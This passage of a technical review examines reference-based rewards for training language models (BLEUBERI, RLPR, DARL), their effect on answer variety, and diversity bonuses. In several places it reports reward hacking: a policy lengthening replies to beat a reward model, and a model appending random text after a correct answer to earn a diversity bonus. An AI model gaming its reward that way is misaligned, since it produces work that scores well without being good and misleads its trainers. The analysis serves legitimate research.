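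The reference delayed the hacking by about a third but did not prevent it, since a longer reply could still beat the reference. The evidence is limited to training curves for one reward model and one kind of conversation. In the same experiments, rewarding a simple win or loss instead of a probability also delayed the hacking, so the form of the reward mattered as well as the reference.

The *Echo-N1* experiments also show that a judge's average accuracy may be a poor guide to its effect in training. On held-out pairs of replies, WorldPM chose the preferred one 98.0% of the time. The judge that *Echo-N1* eventually used chose it 93.3% of the time, under a stricter test that required the right choice with the replies shown in both orders. Yet with the second judge, the reward rose steadily and the replies did not become much longer. The policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads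 probability over possible next words, rose and then fell during training. *Echo-N1* did not compare how many different good replies the chatbot could give to the same message before and after training.

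## BLEUBERI: training a chat model on word overlap

*BLEUBERI* is the best evidence that training a chatbot to raise its BLEU score need not harm it, even though BLEU is a much cruder grader than an LLM judge. Chang and colleagues trained small language models to follow instructions, with BLEU against a stored answer as the only reward. The models improved about as much as others trained with a reward model, a neural network that predicts which answers people prefer.

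Earlier attempts to train on BLEU, mostly in machine translation, had disappointing results. A higher score did not reliably mean a better translation, and training mostly raised the probability of words the model already rated as likely instead of teaching it better ones.

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports an example of the first problem. Google trained an English-to-French system in the usual way, then trained it further to raise its score on a version of BLEU adapted to single sentences. BLEU rose from 40.35 to 41.16, but bilingual raters who scored 500 examples from 0 to 6 gave an average of 4.46 before the extra training and 4.44 after it. Google left this step out when it tested the system on its production data.

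Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) give evidence for the second problem in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*. Training a German-to-English system on BLEU raised its score from 30.31 to 30.73. Training it with a reward of 1 for every output, which carries no information about quality, still raised the score to 30.72. They suspected that training was just reinforcing whatever the model already tended to write. The model's entropy, which is lower when it concentrates probability on fewer next words, fell from 3.45 to 2.82 under the BLEU reward. *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) disputes part of this account, with evidence that BLEU can rise without such a concentration and that the choice of reward matters.

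### Picking the answer that people prefer

Before training anything, Chang and colleagues tested whether BLEU can pick the better of two chat answers. They used data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two language models and vote for the answer they prefer. After dropping ties and answers longer than 512 tokens (word pieces), they had 889 prompts. Nine language models wrote references for these prompts, and the answer with the higher BLEU score counted as the winner.

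| How the winner was chosen | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference by Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
| The longer answer always wins | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references by different models | 74.2% |
| Reward model with 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model with 27 billion parameters | 75.6% or 77.6% |

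The last row has two figures because Chang and colleagues give 75.6% in their introduction and 77.6% where they describe the study. BLEU with five references therefore trails the larger reward model by either 12 or 30 of the 889 pairs. If the lower figure is correct, the larger reward model is slightly worse than the smaller one.

More references helped, but the table doesn't show by how much, because some of the rise came from better references. The set of two came from Gemini and DeepSeek-V3, and Claude, one of the best single sources, first appeared in the set of four. Five references scored at most about two points higher than the best single reference.

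The quality of the reference mattered more. Comparing answers with references from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, was less accurate than picking the longer answer. Agreement with people also fell as the gap in length between references and answers grew, with a correlation of −0.78 across the reference models. Gemini's references were 4.5 times as long as the answers under comparison, and Claude's were 1.6 times as long. Chang and colleagues suggest that a longer text contains more unmatched word runs, which obscure the useful matches.

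BLEU's brevity penalty probably contributes too. If two answers have equal precision but one is 20% longer, the penalty gives the longer answer a score $e^{4.5-4.5/1.2} \approx 2.1$ times as high when the reference is 4.5 times as long as the shorter answer. When the reference is 1.6 times as long, the factor is only $e^{1.6-1.6/1.2} \approx 1.3$. With very long references, BLEU therefore comes closer to simply picking the longer answer.

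For one prompt, BLEU ranked the better answer first because it shared the reference's format. The user asked whether some investment advice was fraudulent and wanted the reply in JSON, a common data format, with one field for the reasoning and another for the verdict. Both answers said that the advice was fraudulent, but only one used JSON. It scored 8.7 out of 100, and the other scored 2.7. Both scores are very low because there are many ways to explain why a promised return of 200% is suspicious.

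To compare subjects, Chang and colleagues sorted 18,219 Chatbot Arena examples into six groups and used Claude's answers as references. BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code. It did poorly on mathematics and reasoning, probably because the same result can be written in many ways. The program that splits text into words for BLEU may also handle equations badly. Another likely reason is that one wrong number can make a mathematical answer wrong, but BLEU lowers the score only slightly for one wrong word in a long answer, as it did for "Monday" in the committee example.

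The study also left out many cases that are hard for BLEU. It excluded pairs that users considered equally good, and its 512-token limit removed long answers. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) cites several studies in which overlap measures agree poorly with people's preferences on long answers. Both findings can be right if BLEU works for comparing short answers that clearly differ in quality.

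### How GRPO uses the score

For training, Chang and colleagues used GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt. As before, an answer's advantage $A_i$ is its reward relative to the group's mean and standard deviation. The training program changes the model's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i)$$

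Here $G$ is the number of answers in the group and $\pi_\theta(y_i)$ is the probability that the model writes answer $y_i$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i)$ is the direction that makes this answer more probable, and a negative advantage reverses that direction. The standard version of GRPO also limits how far one step can move the model and penalizes it for drifting from its starting point. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so the update for the opening words also depends on everything that follows them.

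Chang and colleagues drew 50,000 prompts from Tülu 3, a public collection of instructions with answers. Most were writing tasks, because BLEU had done well on writing. People had written 45% of the reference answers and language models the rest. Before training, the model answered all 50,000 prompts. They then trained it on the 5,000 prompts whose answers had the lowest BLEU scores.

This choice of hard prompts made a large difference. In a smaller experiment with 1,000 prompts, the Qwen2.5-7B model reached an average benchmark score of 45.3 after training on the hardest prompts, compared with 40.7 for random prompts, 38.8 for medium and 33.4 for the easiest.

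### Results of the training

Chang and colleagues trained three models that had not yet had their developers' chat training. They gave one of them, Llama, a round of supervised fine-tuning first because it could barely handle chat prompts. They tested the trained models on MT-Bench, two versions of Arena-Hard, and WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult requests from real users. GPT-4.1 mini judged the answers. The table gives the average score over the four benchmarks.

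| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| GRPO, random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | not tested |
| Supervised, one pass over the prompts | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| GRPO, BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO, 8-billion-parameter reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Supervised, as many steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| The developer's own chat version | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

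The BLEU reward raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 10.3 points, and the reward model raised it by 11.6. Nearly all of that gap came from MT-Bench, where the BLEU-trained model scored 70.8 and the other scored 76.8. On the other three benchmarks, the two were within 0.6 points of each other. A random reward, used as a control like Choshen and colleagues' constant reward, gave almost no gain on the larger Qwen model and made the smaller one worse. So the improvement came from what BLEU measures, unlike the gain in Choshen and colleagues' translation system.

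Supervised fine-tuning matched or beat the BLEU reward when Chang and colleagues gave both the same number of training steps. It scored 1.2 points higher on Qwen2.5-7B and 3.9 points higher on Qwen2.5-3B, and tied on Llama. GRPO with the BLEU reward took 1,250 steps, because each of the 5,000 prompts needed eight answers and each step covered 32 answers. One supervised pass over the same prompts takes far fewer steps. Chang and colleagues note that no comparison of such different methods is strictly fair, but the results don't show that rewarding overlap with a reference works better than training the model to reproduce it.

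BLEU did have an advantage in factual accuracy. Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with an automatic tool that extracts the claims in an answer and checks them by web search. On two sets of questions that need long answers, the BLEU-trained Qwen2.5-7B scored 89.0 and 54.2, while the model trained with a reward model scored 87.0 and 50.5. The two were nearly equal on a third set, of short questions. The advantage is plausible because BLEU gives more credit to answers that contain the names and numbers in the reference. A fast implementation of BLEU can also score an answer up to 48 times faster than the smaller reward model.

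Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B again on the 1,000 hardest prompts, with references from different models, to see whether the source of the references mattered.

| References | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| The Tülu 3 answers | 45.3 |
| Five per prompt (Tülu 3, o4-mini, Claude, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini) | 44.2 |
| o4-mini | 42.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.2 |
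| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6 |

Scoring against five references worked better than using most single ones but worse than using the Tülu 3 answers alone, though the 1.1-point gap may be noise. Using several references helped little here, as in translation. Llama-3.1-8B is much weaker than DeepSeek-V3, yet its references worked slightly better. Only Gemini's references left the model about where it started. They averaged 670 tokens, but training limited the model's answers to 512, so it could not match the length of a typical reference.

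Chang and colleagues also had two people compare the BLEU-trained Qwen2.5-7B with the one trained by a reward model, on 120 prompts. The first annotator rated the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of cases, and the second in 52.5%. This measure counts every tie in BLEU's favour, so two equally good models would each score above 50%. The second annotator preferred the other model in the remaining 47.5% of cases, which could mean a slight preference against BLEU. Both annotators were co-authors of the paper, but they didn't know which model had written each answer. When both had a clear preference, their agreement was only fair, with a kappa of 0.34. The results suggest that the two models are roughly equal but can't rule out a modest gap in either direction.

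### Why a crude score can train well

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that in GRPO, the advantage depends entirely on an answer's value relative to the rest of its group. A single reference therefore does no harm if it halves every answer's BLEU score or takes the same number of points off each, because the advantages stay the same. Only the order of the answers and the relative spacing between their scores matter.

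Early in training, ranking answers roughly correctly is easy because the starting models often ignore the instruction. Given a prompt for headlines about a new source of bio-energy, Qwen2.5-7B replied with a question about counting fruit, some computer code and a few Korean characters. Almost any sensible answer would share more words with the reference. After training with either BLEU or the reward model, it wrote four headlines on the subject.

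The next table gives an invented example with two groups of four answers.

| Group | Answer | BLEU | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | On the wrong subject | 0.01 | −1.21 |
| | Right subject, wrong format | 0.03 | −0.73 |
| | Good | 0.09 | +0.73 |
| | Good, worded more like the reference | 0.11 | +1.21 |
| Later in training | Good | 0.10 | −1.21 |
| | Good | 0.11 | −0.73 |
| | Good | 0.14 | +0.73 |
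| | Good, worded more like the reference | 0.15 | +1.21 |

In the first group, BLEU gives low scores even to the good answers, but the training still moves the model away from the two bad ones. As a side effect, it also pushes the model slightly towards the reference's wording.

This may also explain why the 2016 translation system gained so little. Google already subtracted the average reward of 15 sampled translations, so comparing outputs for the same input was not new. But ordinary training had already made the system good at translating, and its samples probably differed mostly in wording. A chat model without chat training produces both good and terrible answers to the same prompt, so training on a crude score can correct much more. Chang and colleagues credit their success to stronger starting models, better references and a better training algorithm. The stronger starting models probably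 matter most.

### When the ranking should stop helping

The second group in the table shows what should happen as a model improves. All four answers are good, so their order depends only on how closely they match the reference. Their scores are closer together than the first group's, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation and gives them the same advantages as before. The model is now pushed towards the reference's wording as strongly as it was once pushed away from nonsense. A grader that marks answers only right or wrong would give all four the same reward, and *RePO* (2025) points out that this push vanishes in any group with equal rewards. BLEU scores are rarely equal, so the push continues. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a 2025 proposal to leave out the division, which would make small differences matter less.

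The experiment with easy prompts fits this account. The starting model already scored highest on these prompts, so it had fewer gross faults to correct. Chang and colleagues write that training improved the model in every setup, but its average score fell slightly, from 34.3 to 33.4, after training on easy prompts.

Choosing the hardest prompts may also become counterproductive as models improve, because a low BLEU score can come from a valid alternative as well as a bad answer. Most low scores probably come from bad answers when the model has no chat training. With a strong model, the same rule would select more prompts where the reference is a poor guide, and training would concentrate on them. Nobody has tested this with BLEUBERI, because Chang and colleagues deliberately avoided models that already had extensive chat training. The developers' own chat versions also beat every BLEU-trained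 model, by 5.8 to 7.9 points.

With longer training, the model might also learn to raise its BLEU score without improving its answers. Chang and colleagues stopped after one pass over 5,000 prompts. *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO* (2025) trained a speech model to answer spoken questions and compared BLEU with four other overlap measures as the reward. Each reward gave the best result on its own measure and usually did worse on the others. BLEU had the highest average, but the pattern suggests that some of the gain from such a reward is specific to the measure.

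### Creative tasks and answers that begin "Certainly!"

A reward based on one reference should do the most damage on tasks with many good answers. Chang and colleagues claim that BLEUBERI "does not compromise creativity". On WildBench's creative tasks, Qwen2.5-7B scored 66.7 when trained with BLEU, 67.2 when trained with a reward model, and 51.3 before this training. The BLEU-trained model scored 3.1 points lower than the reward-model-trained one for Qwen2.5-3B and 3.1 points higher for Llama.

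These scores show that the model's creative answers remained good. Like the win rates in Shi and colleagues' study, they don't show whether it could still give many different ones. The judge rated one answer to each prompt, so a model that had learned one good story about a lighthouse would score as well as a model that could write fifty. The models also wrote their answers by greedy decoding, which means taking the most probable next token every time, so the same prompt should always produce the same answer.

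The test for narrowing suggested for Shi and colleagues' models, which counts distinct approaches among many sampled answers, would work here too. It would also have to include the models trained with a reward model and with a random reward, because reinforcement learning may cause some narrowing whatever the reward. Choshen and colleagues found that even a constant reward concentrates a model's probability on fewer words.

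The trained models' opening words support this. After training with BLEU, Qwen2.5-3B began 51.6% of its answers with "Certainly!" and Qwen2.5-7B began 27.1% that way. That opening appears in under 1% of the Tülu 3 references, so the models did not learn it by matching them. After training with the reward model, they instead began 70.6% and 35.2% of their answers, respectively, with "Sure!" Neither opening was common in the starting models or in any version of Llama. Chang and colleagues think GRPO amplified a slight tendency left over from Qwen's original training.

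GRPO gives every word in an answer the same credit, which makes this plausible. Suppose that answers starting with "Certainly!" are a little more likely to follow the instruction. The whole answer then earns a positive advantage, and the opening word becomes more probable. BLEU does little to stop this, because one unmatched word in an answer of several hundred barely lowers the score. The reward model also made the format more uniform. Qwen2.5-7B used Markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists and bold text, in 90.8% of its answers, compared with 71.2% under BLEU. On these surface features, training towards a reference made the answers less uniform than training with a reward model did.

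## RLPR and DARL: training a model to make the reference likely

Chang and colleagues rewarded a model for writing words that also occur in the reference. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, instead reward a model for reasoning that makes the reference more likely, whatever answer the model then writes. If training on one reference answer makes a model's answers less varied, RLPR should have this effect. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DARL*, argue that it does, and they add a bonus for answers that differ from the reference. Their models score better, but the paper doesn't show that RLPR reduces variety more than other reinforcement learning does. Variety also falls when training only checks whether the final answer is correct.

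### The reward in RLPR

The model first writes its reasoning $z$ about a question $x$, then a final answer $y$. The training program cuts out $y$, puts the reference $y^*$ in its place and runs the text through the same model, which gives a probability for each token of the reference. The reward is the average of these probabilities:

$$r(y^*,z,x)=\frac{1}{|y^*|}\sum_{i} p_\theta\left(y^*_i \mid x, z, y^*_{<i}\right)$$

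Here $|y^*|$ is the number of tokens in the reference, and $y^*_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before token $i$.

Yu and colleagues average the probabilities because a single unlikely word can dominate their product. If one response gives the three tokens of a reference probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, and another gives them 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9, the second product is five times the first, while the averages are 0.54 and 0.55. Averaging therefore penalizes a response less for using a synonym of a word in the reference. When they trained with a product-based reward, accuracy on TheoremQA, a set of science questions, was 33.5%, compared with 55.4% with the average.

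They also subtract the average probability the model assigns to the reference without reasoning, so an easily guessed reference earns little reward, and they set negative results to zero.

Suppose a news report states that a committee has put off its vote to Friday. The question is what happened to the vote, and the reference is "Postponed until Friday". The table shows four invented responses, with each word counted as one token.

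| Reasoning ends with | Final answer | Probabilities of the reference's words | Reward | Advantage in GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "postponed until Friday" | Postponed until Friday | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.90 | +1.00 |
| "postponed until Friday" | Delayed to Friday | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.90 | +1.00 |
| "delayed to Friday" | Delayed to Friday | 0.30, 0.60, 0.90 | 0.60 | −1.03 |
| "postponed until Monday" | Postponed until Monday | 0.90, 0.90, 0.03 | 0.61 | −0.97 |

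The second response ends in a valid alternative and earns the same reward as the first, because the program doesn't use the final answer. A wrong answer after the same reasoning would also get 0.90. The third response ends in the same valid answer as the second, but its reasoning uses other words, so the model gives "Postponed" a lower probability. Its reward is slightly lower than that of the response with the wrong day, and training discourages both about equally. Subtracting the probability without reasoning makes no difference here, because it is the same for all four responses.

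RLPR therefore trains a model to reason towards the reference. For a short factual answer, this mostly affects the wording, but for an open request it can affect the content. If the reference recommends a holiday in Lisbon and the reasoning makes a good case for Kyoto, the model will probably give "Lisbon" a low probability.

Yu and colleagues checked the probability reward against human judgment on 50 general questions and 50 mathematical ones, each with both right and wrong responses. They measured how often a reward ranks a right response above a wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. A rule-based checker scored 0.95 on mathematics but only 0.61 on the general questions, where it mostly failed by rejecting right answers. A model trained as a checker scored 0.92 on mathematics and 0.69 on the general questions. The probability reward beat the trained checker by at least 2% on mathematics and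 20% on the general questions.

RLPR thus seems to reject fewer correct responses than rule-based matching does. But the test compares correct responses with wrong ones, so it can't show whether the reward favors the correct responses worded most like the reference.

RLPR limits that preference by dropping questions on which the eight sampled responses earn nearly equal rewards. This keeps GRPO from magnifying tiny differences between good answers, which it can do when BLEU is the reward. The filter would not help in the example above, where a change of wording lowers the reward by 0.30.

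RLPR improved average accuracy on seven reasoning benchmarks. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 40.9% to 53.6%, compared with 52.6% after training with a rule-based checker. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 35.6% to 42.3%, compared with 38.5% with the checker.

### The bonus in DARL

Huang and colleagues argue that methods like RLPR overfit to the reference. DARL keeps RLPR's reward and adds a term that does depend on the model's own answer. It first computes how much less probable the model finds its own answer than the reference, after the same reasoning:

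$$\Delta r=\max\left(r(y^*,z,x)-r(y,z,x),\ 0\right)$$

The total reward is

$$\bar r=\alpha\, r(y^*,z,x)+\beta\, g,\qquad g=\begin{cases}\Delta r & \text{if } \gamma\,\Delta r\le r(y^*,z,x)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

So $g$ equals the gap $\Delta r$ up to a limit of $r(y^*,z,x)/\gamma$, and 0 beyond that. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ sum to 1, and by default $\beta=0.01$ and $\gamma=10$. The limit grows with the model's confidence in the reference. An answer may fall short of the reference by up to 0.09 if the reference has an average probability of 0.90, but only by up to 0.03 if that probability is 0.30. Huang and colleagues reason that a model confident in the reference is probably right, so its other answers probably agree with the reference too.

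With $r(y^*,z,x)=0.90$, the reference term contributes 0.891 and the bonus is as follows:

| The model's own answer | Its average probability | $\Delta r$ | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical to the reference | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| More probable than the reference | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Slightly less probable | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.0006 |
| Much less probable | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0 |

So a valid alternative earns no bonus if the model gives it a higher probability than the reference. Only answers with a slightly lower probability than the reference earn one, and some of them may be wrong. In a twenty-word answer, replacing one right word with a very unlikely wrong one lowers the average probability by at most 0.05, which is within the limit. BLEU gave credit for "Monday" for a similar reason.

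The bonus is also tiny. Under the formula and default settings, it is at most $0.01 \times r/10$, a thousandth of the reward for the reference. GRPO could magnify it when a group's rewards are otherwise almost equal, but RLPR drops those groups. Huang and colleagues follow RLPR's training closely, so it is surprising that the bonus would make a large difference.

### Comparing the two methods

Yet the gaps between DARL and RLPR are large on some benchmarks:

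| Benchmark | Qwen, RLPR | Qwen, DARL | Llama, RLPR | Llama, DARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six reasoning benchmarks | 50.0 | 51.3 | 38.1 | 38.2 |
| Logic puzzles (AutoLogic, English) | 31.9 | 43.9 | 34.9 | 42.0 |
| Code (HumanEval) | 56.7 | 75.0 | 63.4 | 64.0 |
| Code with stricter tests (HumanEval+) | 59.1 | 73.2 | 62.2 | 61.6 |
| Writing (WritingBench) | 67.5 | 70.9 | 53.5 | 71.6 |

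Qwen's gain on the reasoning benchmarks comes almost entirely from AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, where its score rose from 16.3 to 23.3. Its average gain on the other five benchmarks is 0.2 points. Every AIME answer is a whole number, so accepting more wordings of the answer can't explain the improvement there, though more varied reasoning could.

RLPR's Qwen model scores 2.4 points higher on HumanEval+ than on HumanEval. HumanEval+ has the same problems but stricter tests, so a model should not score higher on it. The gap suggests that scores vary noticeably between runs.

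Huang and colleagues also ran an ablation, in which they trained Qwen with and without the bonus and tested it on three benchmarks. The version without the bonus should be RLPR itself, but its scores differ from those in the main comparison:

| Training | AutoLogic | HumanEval+ | WritingBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLPR in the main comparison | 31.9 | 59.1 | 67.5 | 52.8 |
| Ablation, no bonus | 42.35 | 67.68 | 67.54 | 59.19 |
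| Ablation, bonus with a fixed limit | 42.98 | 71.95 | 68.16 | 61.03 |
| Ablation, bonus with a growing limit (DARL) | 43.87 | 73.17 | 70.89 | 62.64 |

DARL scores 9.8 points higher than the RLPR model in the main comparison, but a model without any bonus already scores 6.4 points higher. About two thirds of the gain on these benchmarks must therefore come from something other than the bonus, which accounts for at most the remaining 3.45 points (from 59.19 to 62.64).

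Even that figure is uncertain. The gain on HumanEval+ is nine problems out of 164, and it fell to zero when Huang and colleagues raised the weight $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.05. At 0.10, the gain was two problems. A real effect could be this sensitive to $\beta$, but chance could also produce this pattern.

The clearest apparent sign that RLPR does damage, a drop in Llama's writing score from 66.3 to 53.5, may be the result of a copying error. Five of the seven scores in Llama's row before RLPR training, including the 66.3, are identical to those of General Reasoner, a different model built on Qwen. Someone probably copied figures from one row into the other, and there is no way to tell which row is right. Qwen's writing score rose from 38.3 to 67.5 under RLPR.

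A rule-based check of the answer ignores how probable the reference is, yet training with it left both models with lower writing scores than RLPR did, 20.7 for Llama and 54.5 for Qwen. So if RLPR did harm Llama's writing, the reference is not the obvious cause.

As with the creative-task scores of the BLEUBERI models, a high writing score also shows only that single answers are good.

### Two measures of variety

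Huang and colleagues measured variety in two ways. The first was the policy's entropy during training. Entropy fell quickly at the start under both methods and was higher under DARL in the middle of training. Late in training, it levelled off under DARL but kept rising under RLPR.

This is weak evidence that RLPR narrows a model, since a policy that kept narrowing should not have rising entropy. Huang and colleagues treat DARL's higher entropy as variety, but when RLPR's entropy rises, they credit DARL with avoiding "excessive randomness". Entropy alone cannot distinguish variety from randomness. Most of a response is also reasoning, so its entropy probably depends little on the final answer.

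Yu and colleagues saw no entropy collapse in their runs, but they had chosen a setting to prevent it. GRPO normally stops pushing an output once a step has changed its probability by a certain proportion. They set that limit at 27% for increases and 20% for decreases, so unlikely outputs have more room to gain probability. Huang and colleagues used the same limits for DARL.

The second measure was the probability that each model gave to rewordings of the reference. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote each reference in three ways, with instructions to keep the meaning "strictly the same" and the ideas in the same order. Huang and colleagues read 2,000 randomly chosen rewordings and judged all of them valid. During training, they replaced the model's own answers with the rewordings and recorded the probabilities of the rewordings. DARL gave higher probabilities than RLPR to the rewordings, but also to the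 references.

If the probabilities of the reference and its rewording both rise, the model may have become better at working out the right answer, which makes every correct wording more likely. The rewording's share of their combined probability matters more. Suppose the probability of the reference rises from 0.40 to 0.60 and that of its only rewording from 0.05 to 0.06. The rewording's share has fallen from 11% to 9%, so when the model gives this answer, it is more likely than before to use the reference's words.

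The rewordings are also only paraphrases, so at best they measure variety in phrasing. DARL's main claim is about open tasks such as writing, where the valid alternatives are different stories or different advice. A model that could recommend only Lisbon would do well on this measure if it worded the recommendation in many different ways.

Huang and colleagues print two pairs of responses that show how small the differences between correct answers can be. In a physics question, the reference for a wavelength is "154.55 nm". The RLPR model answered 155 nm and the DARL model answered 1.55e-7 m, which is the same length. The exact value is 154.98 nm, so both answers were closer than the reference. In a chemistry question, the RLPR model gave the reference's "0.00837 M" and the DARL model gave the same value as $8.37 \times 10^{-3}$ M. This fits the idea that RLPR favours the reference's format,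 but it is only one example.

### Variety also falls under answer-only rewards

Before blaming the reference for a loss of variety, we need to know how much variety reinforcement learning removes on its own. Mathematics is a good test case because a checker can accept any solution that reaches the right number. The stored answer therefore covers nearly all valid outputs, and the reward has little reference bias.

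Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, trained versions of Llama and Qwen on mathematics problems, rewarding only a correct final answer. They counted the different final answers each model gave during training, treating mathematically equal answers as the same, and did the same for an equal number of samples from the original model. The models gave fewer different answers during training, and by the end they had solved fewer of the training questions than the original models did with the same number of attempts.

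The trained models gave fewer different answers even to questions they had never solved. Every response to such a question earns zero reward, so the question has no direct effect on the model, and the loss of variety must have spread from other questions. This isn't narrowing in the strict sense, because all the answers to these questions were wrong. But it shows that training can reduce variety even where no reference has penalized any answer.

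Direct evidence of narrowing comes from Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026), in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*. They trained two small Qwen2.5 models on 7,500 mathematics problems, again with a reward only for correct answers. They then sampled eight responses per test problem and measured how varied these were. For the larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the average results over six benchmarks were:

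| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Solved with one response | 36.7% | 37.9% |
| Share of equations that are distinct | 48% | 40% |
| Variety of wording (higher is more varied) | 0.484 | 0.384 |
| Variety of meaning, by embeddings | 0.076 | 0.055 |

A model that makes fewer mistakes may also write fewer distinct equations, so Li and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct responses only. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the share of distinct equations in correct responses fell from 57% to 39%. The comparison is imperfect because it uses only problems that a model solved at least twice, and these differ between models. Still, the same pattern held on the other five benchmarks.

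In theory, this reward should not favour one correct solution over another. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty of strength $\lambda$ for drifting from the starting model $\pi_0$, and the best policy is then

$$\pi^*(y)\propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\lambda}$$

Two outputs with the same reward $R$ keep their initial probability ratio. To find out why some solutions vanish anyway, Li and colleagues simulated a policy with 300 possible responses. Two groups of 20 responses were correct, and each group began with about 48% of the total probability. The other 260 responses were wrong.

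When the simulation drew only 8, 16 or 32 responses per step, one correct group gradually became more likely than the other. By chance, one group gets a few more samples at some step, training reinforces those samples, and the group is then more likely to be sampled at the next step. In a second experiment with 900 runs, some with groups of unequal size, one group's expected number of samples fell below one per step in 92.4% of runs. The group recovered within the next 200 steps in only 2.6% of those runs, because training can't reinforce a response that the model doesn't sample.

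In this simulation, chance decides which of two equally rewarded groups disappears, but reference bias changes the best policy itself. If a solution far from the reference earns 0.9 and another solution earns 1, the formula multiplies the first one's probability relative to the second by $e^{-0.1/\lambda}$. That factor is about 1/7 at $\lambda=0.05$ and 1/22,000 at $\lambda=0.01$, the two values in the simulation. Huang and colleagues trained without the penalty that $\lambda$ weights. Without it, the best policy in theory puts all its probability on the outputs with the highest reward.

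There is therefore good reason to expect reference-based rewards to narrow a model more than answer-only rewards do. The published measurements can't confirm this, because Huang and colleagues measured entropy and rewordings only for DARL and RLPR. For models trained with a rule-based check of the answer, they list only scores.

### A control that would isolate the reference

The missing experiment would use open-ended prompts with at least two good references each, such as Lisbon and Kyoto for a prompt asking for a holiday idea. Researchers would train three copies of one model on the same prompts for the same number of steps. The first copy would get RLPR's reward computed with the first reference, and the second copy would get it computed with the second. The third would get a reward for any answer that a judge rates as good without seeing a reference.

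They would then count the different good recommendations in many samples from each copy and from the untrained model, as in the test suggested for Shi and colleagues' models. Any drop in variety that all three copies share would be due to reinforcement learning in general, and any further drop in the first two would be due to the reference.

Swapping the references adds a second check. If the reference causes the narrowing, the first copy should drift towards Lisbon and the second towards Kyoto. If chance or the starting model's tendencies cause it, both should drift the same way. The judge in the third copy would have its own biases, so a fourth copy with a random reward, like the one Chang and colleagues used, would be a useful baseline.

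### Diversity bonuses and how models game them

Another approach is to reward variety directly. *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a model that recommends a city to visit. After training on a quality reward alone, the model recommended Tokyo in 97 of 100 samples and New York in the other three. The paper doesn't report what the untrained model recommended, so the example doesn't show how much variety the training removed.

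To fix this, they turn each response into an embedding and reward the whole group for spreading out. The obvious score, the average distance between pairs of responses, can rate two answers given twice each above four different answers. Suppose distance is 1 minus similarity. If four responses form two pairs of exact copies, with nothing in common between the pairs, two of the six pairings have distance 0 and four have distance 1, so the average is 0.67. Four different responses that each have a similarity of 0.4 to the others average only 0.60.

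Chen and colleagues instead use the determinant of $L+I$, where $L$ is the table of similarities between responses and $I$ is the identity matrix. The determinant is large only when the responses point in many directions. It is 9 for the two pairs of copies and 13.1 for the four different responses, so it ranks the groups correctly. In the city test, a bonus based on average distance produced recommendations for four cities, and two of them made up 85 of the 100 recommendations. The determinant produced recommendations for eleven cities, with Budapest the most common at 45.

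Models can exploit such a bonus, much as a grammar corrector can gain by leaving errors alone. When Chen and colleagues combined it with a reward for correct final answers, the model learned to give the right answer first, which secured the reward, and then add random or irrelevant text, which earned the bonus. They switched to a reward model that scores the whole response, so that irrelevant text should lower the score.

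Song and colleagues guarded against a similar trick. They rewarded final answers that the model had rarely given to the same question, with a bonus of $\sqrt{1/N}$ for an answer already sampled $N$ times. A model could earn this bonus by attaching an unusual answer to its usual reasoning, so they excluded the final answer from the training update. The bonus could then change only the reasoning before it. The plain bonus helped the models solve more training questions but did not reliably improve their test scores, probably because it also rewarded returning to answers already known to be wrong.

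Li and colleagues compared several ways of keeping variety. The table gives the share of problems solved with one response and, in brackets, the share of equations that are distinct.

| Training | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9% (51%) | 36.7% (48%) |
| Correct-answer reward only | 24.8% (44%) | 37.9% (40%) |
| With a bonus for entropy | 5.3% (99%) | 38.5% (49%) |
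| With the determinant bonus | 14.7% (72%) | 33.0% (54%) |
| With replay of stored solutions | 24.9% (48%) | 41.2% (43%) |

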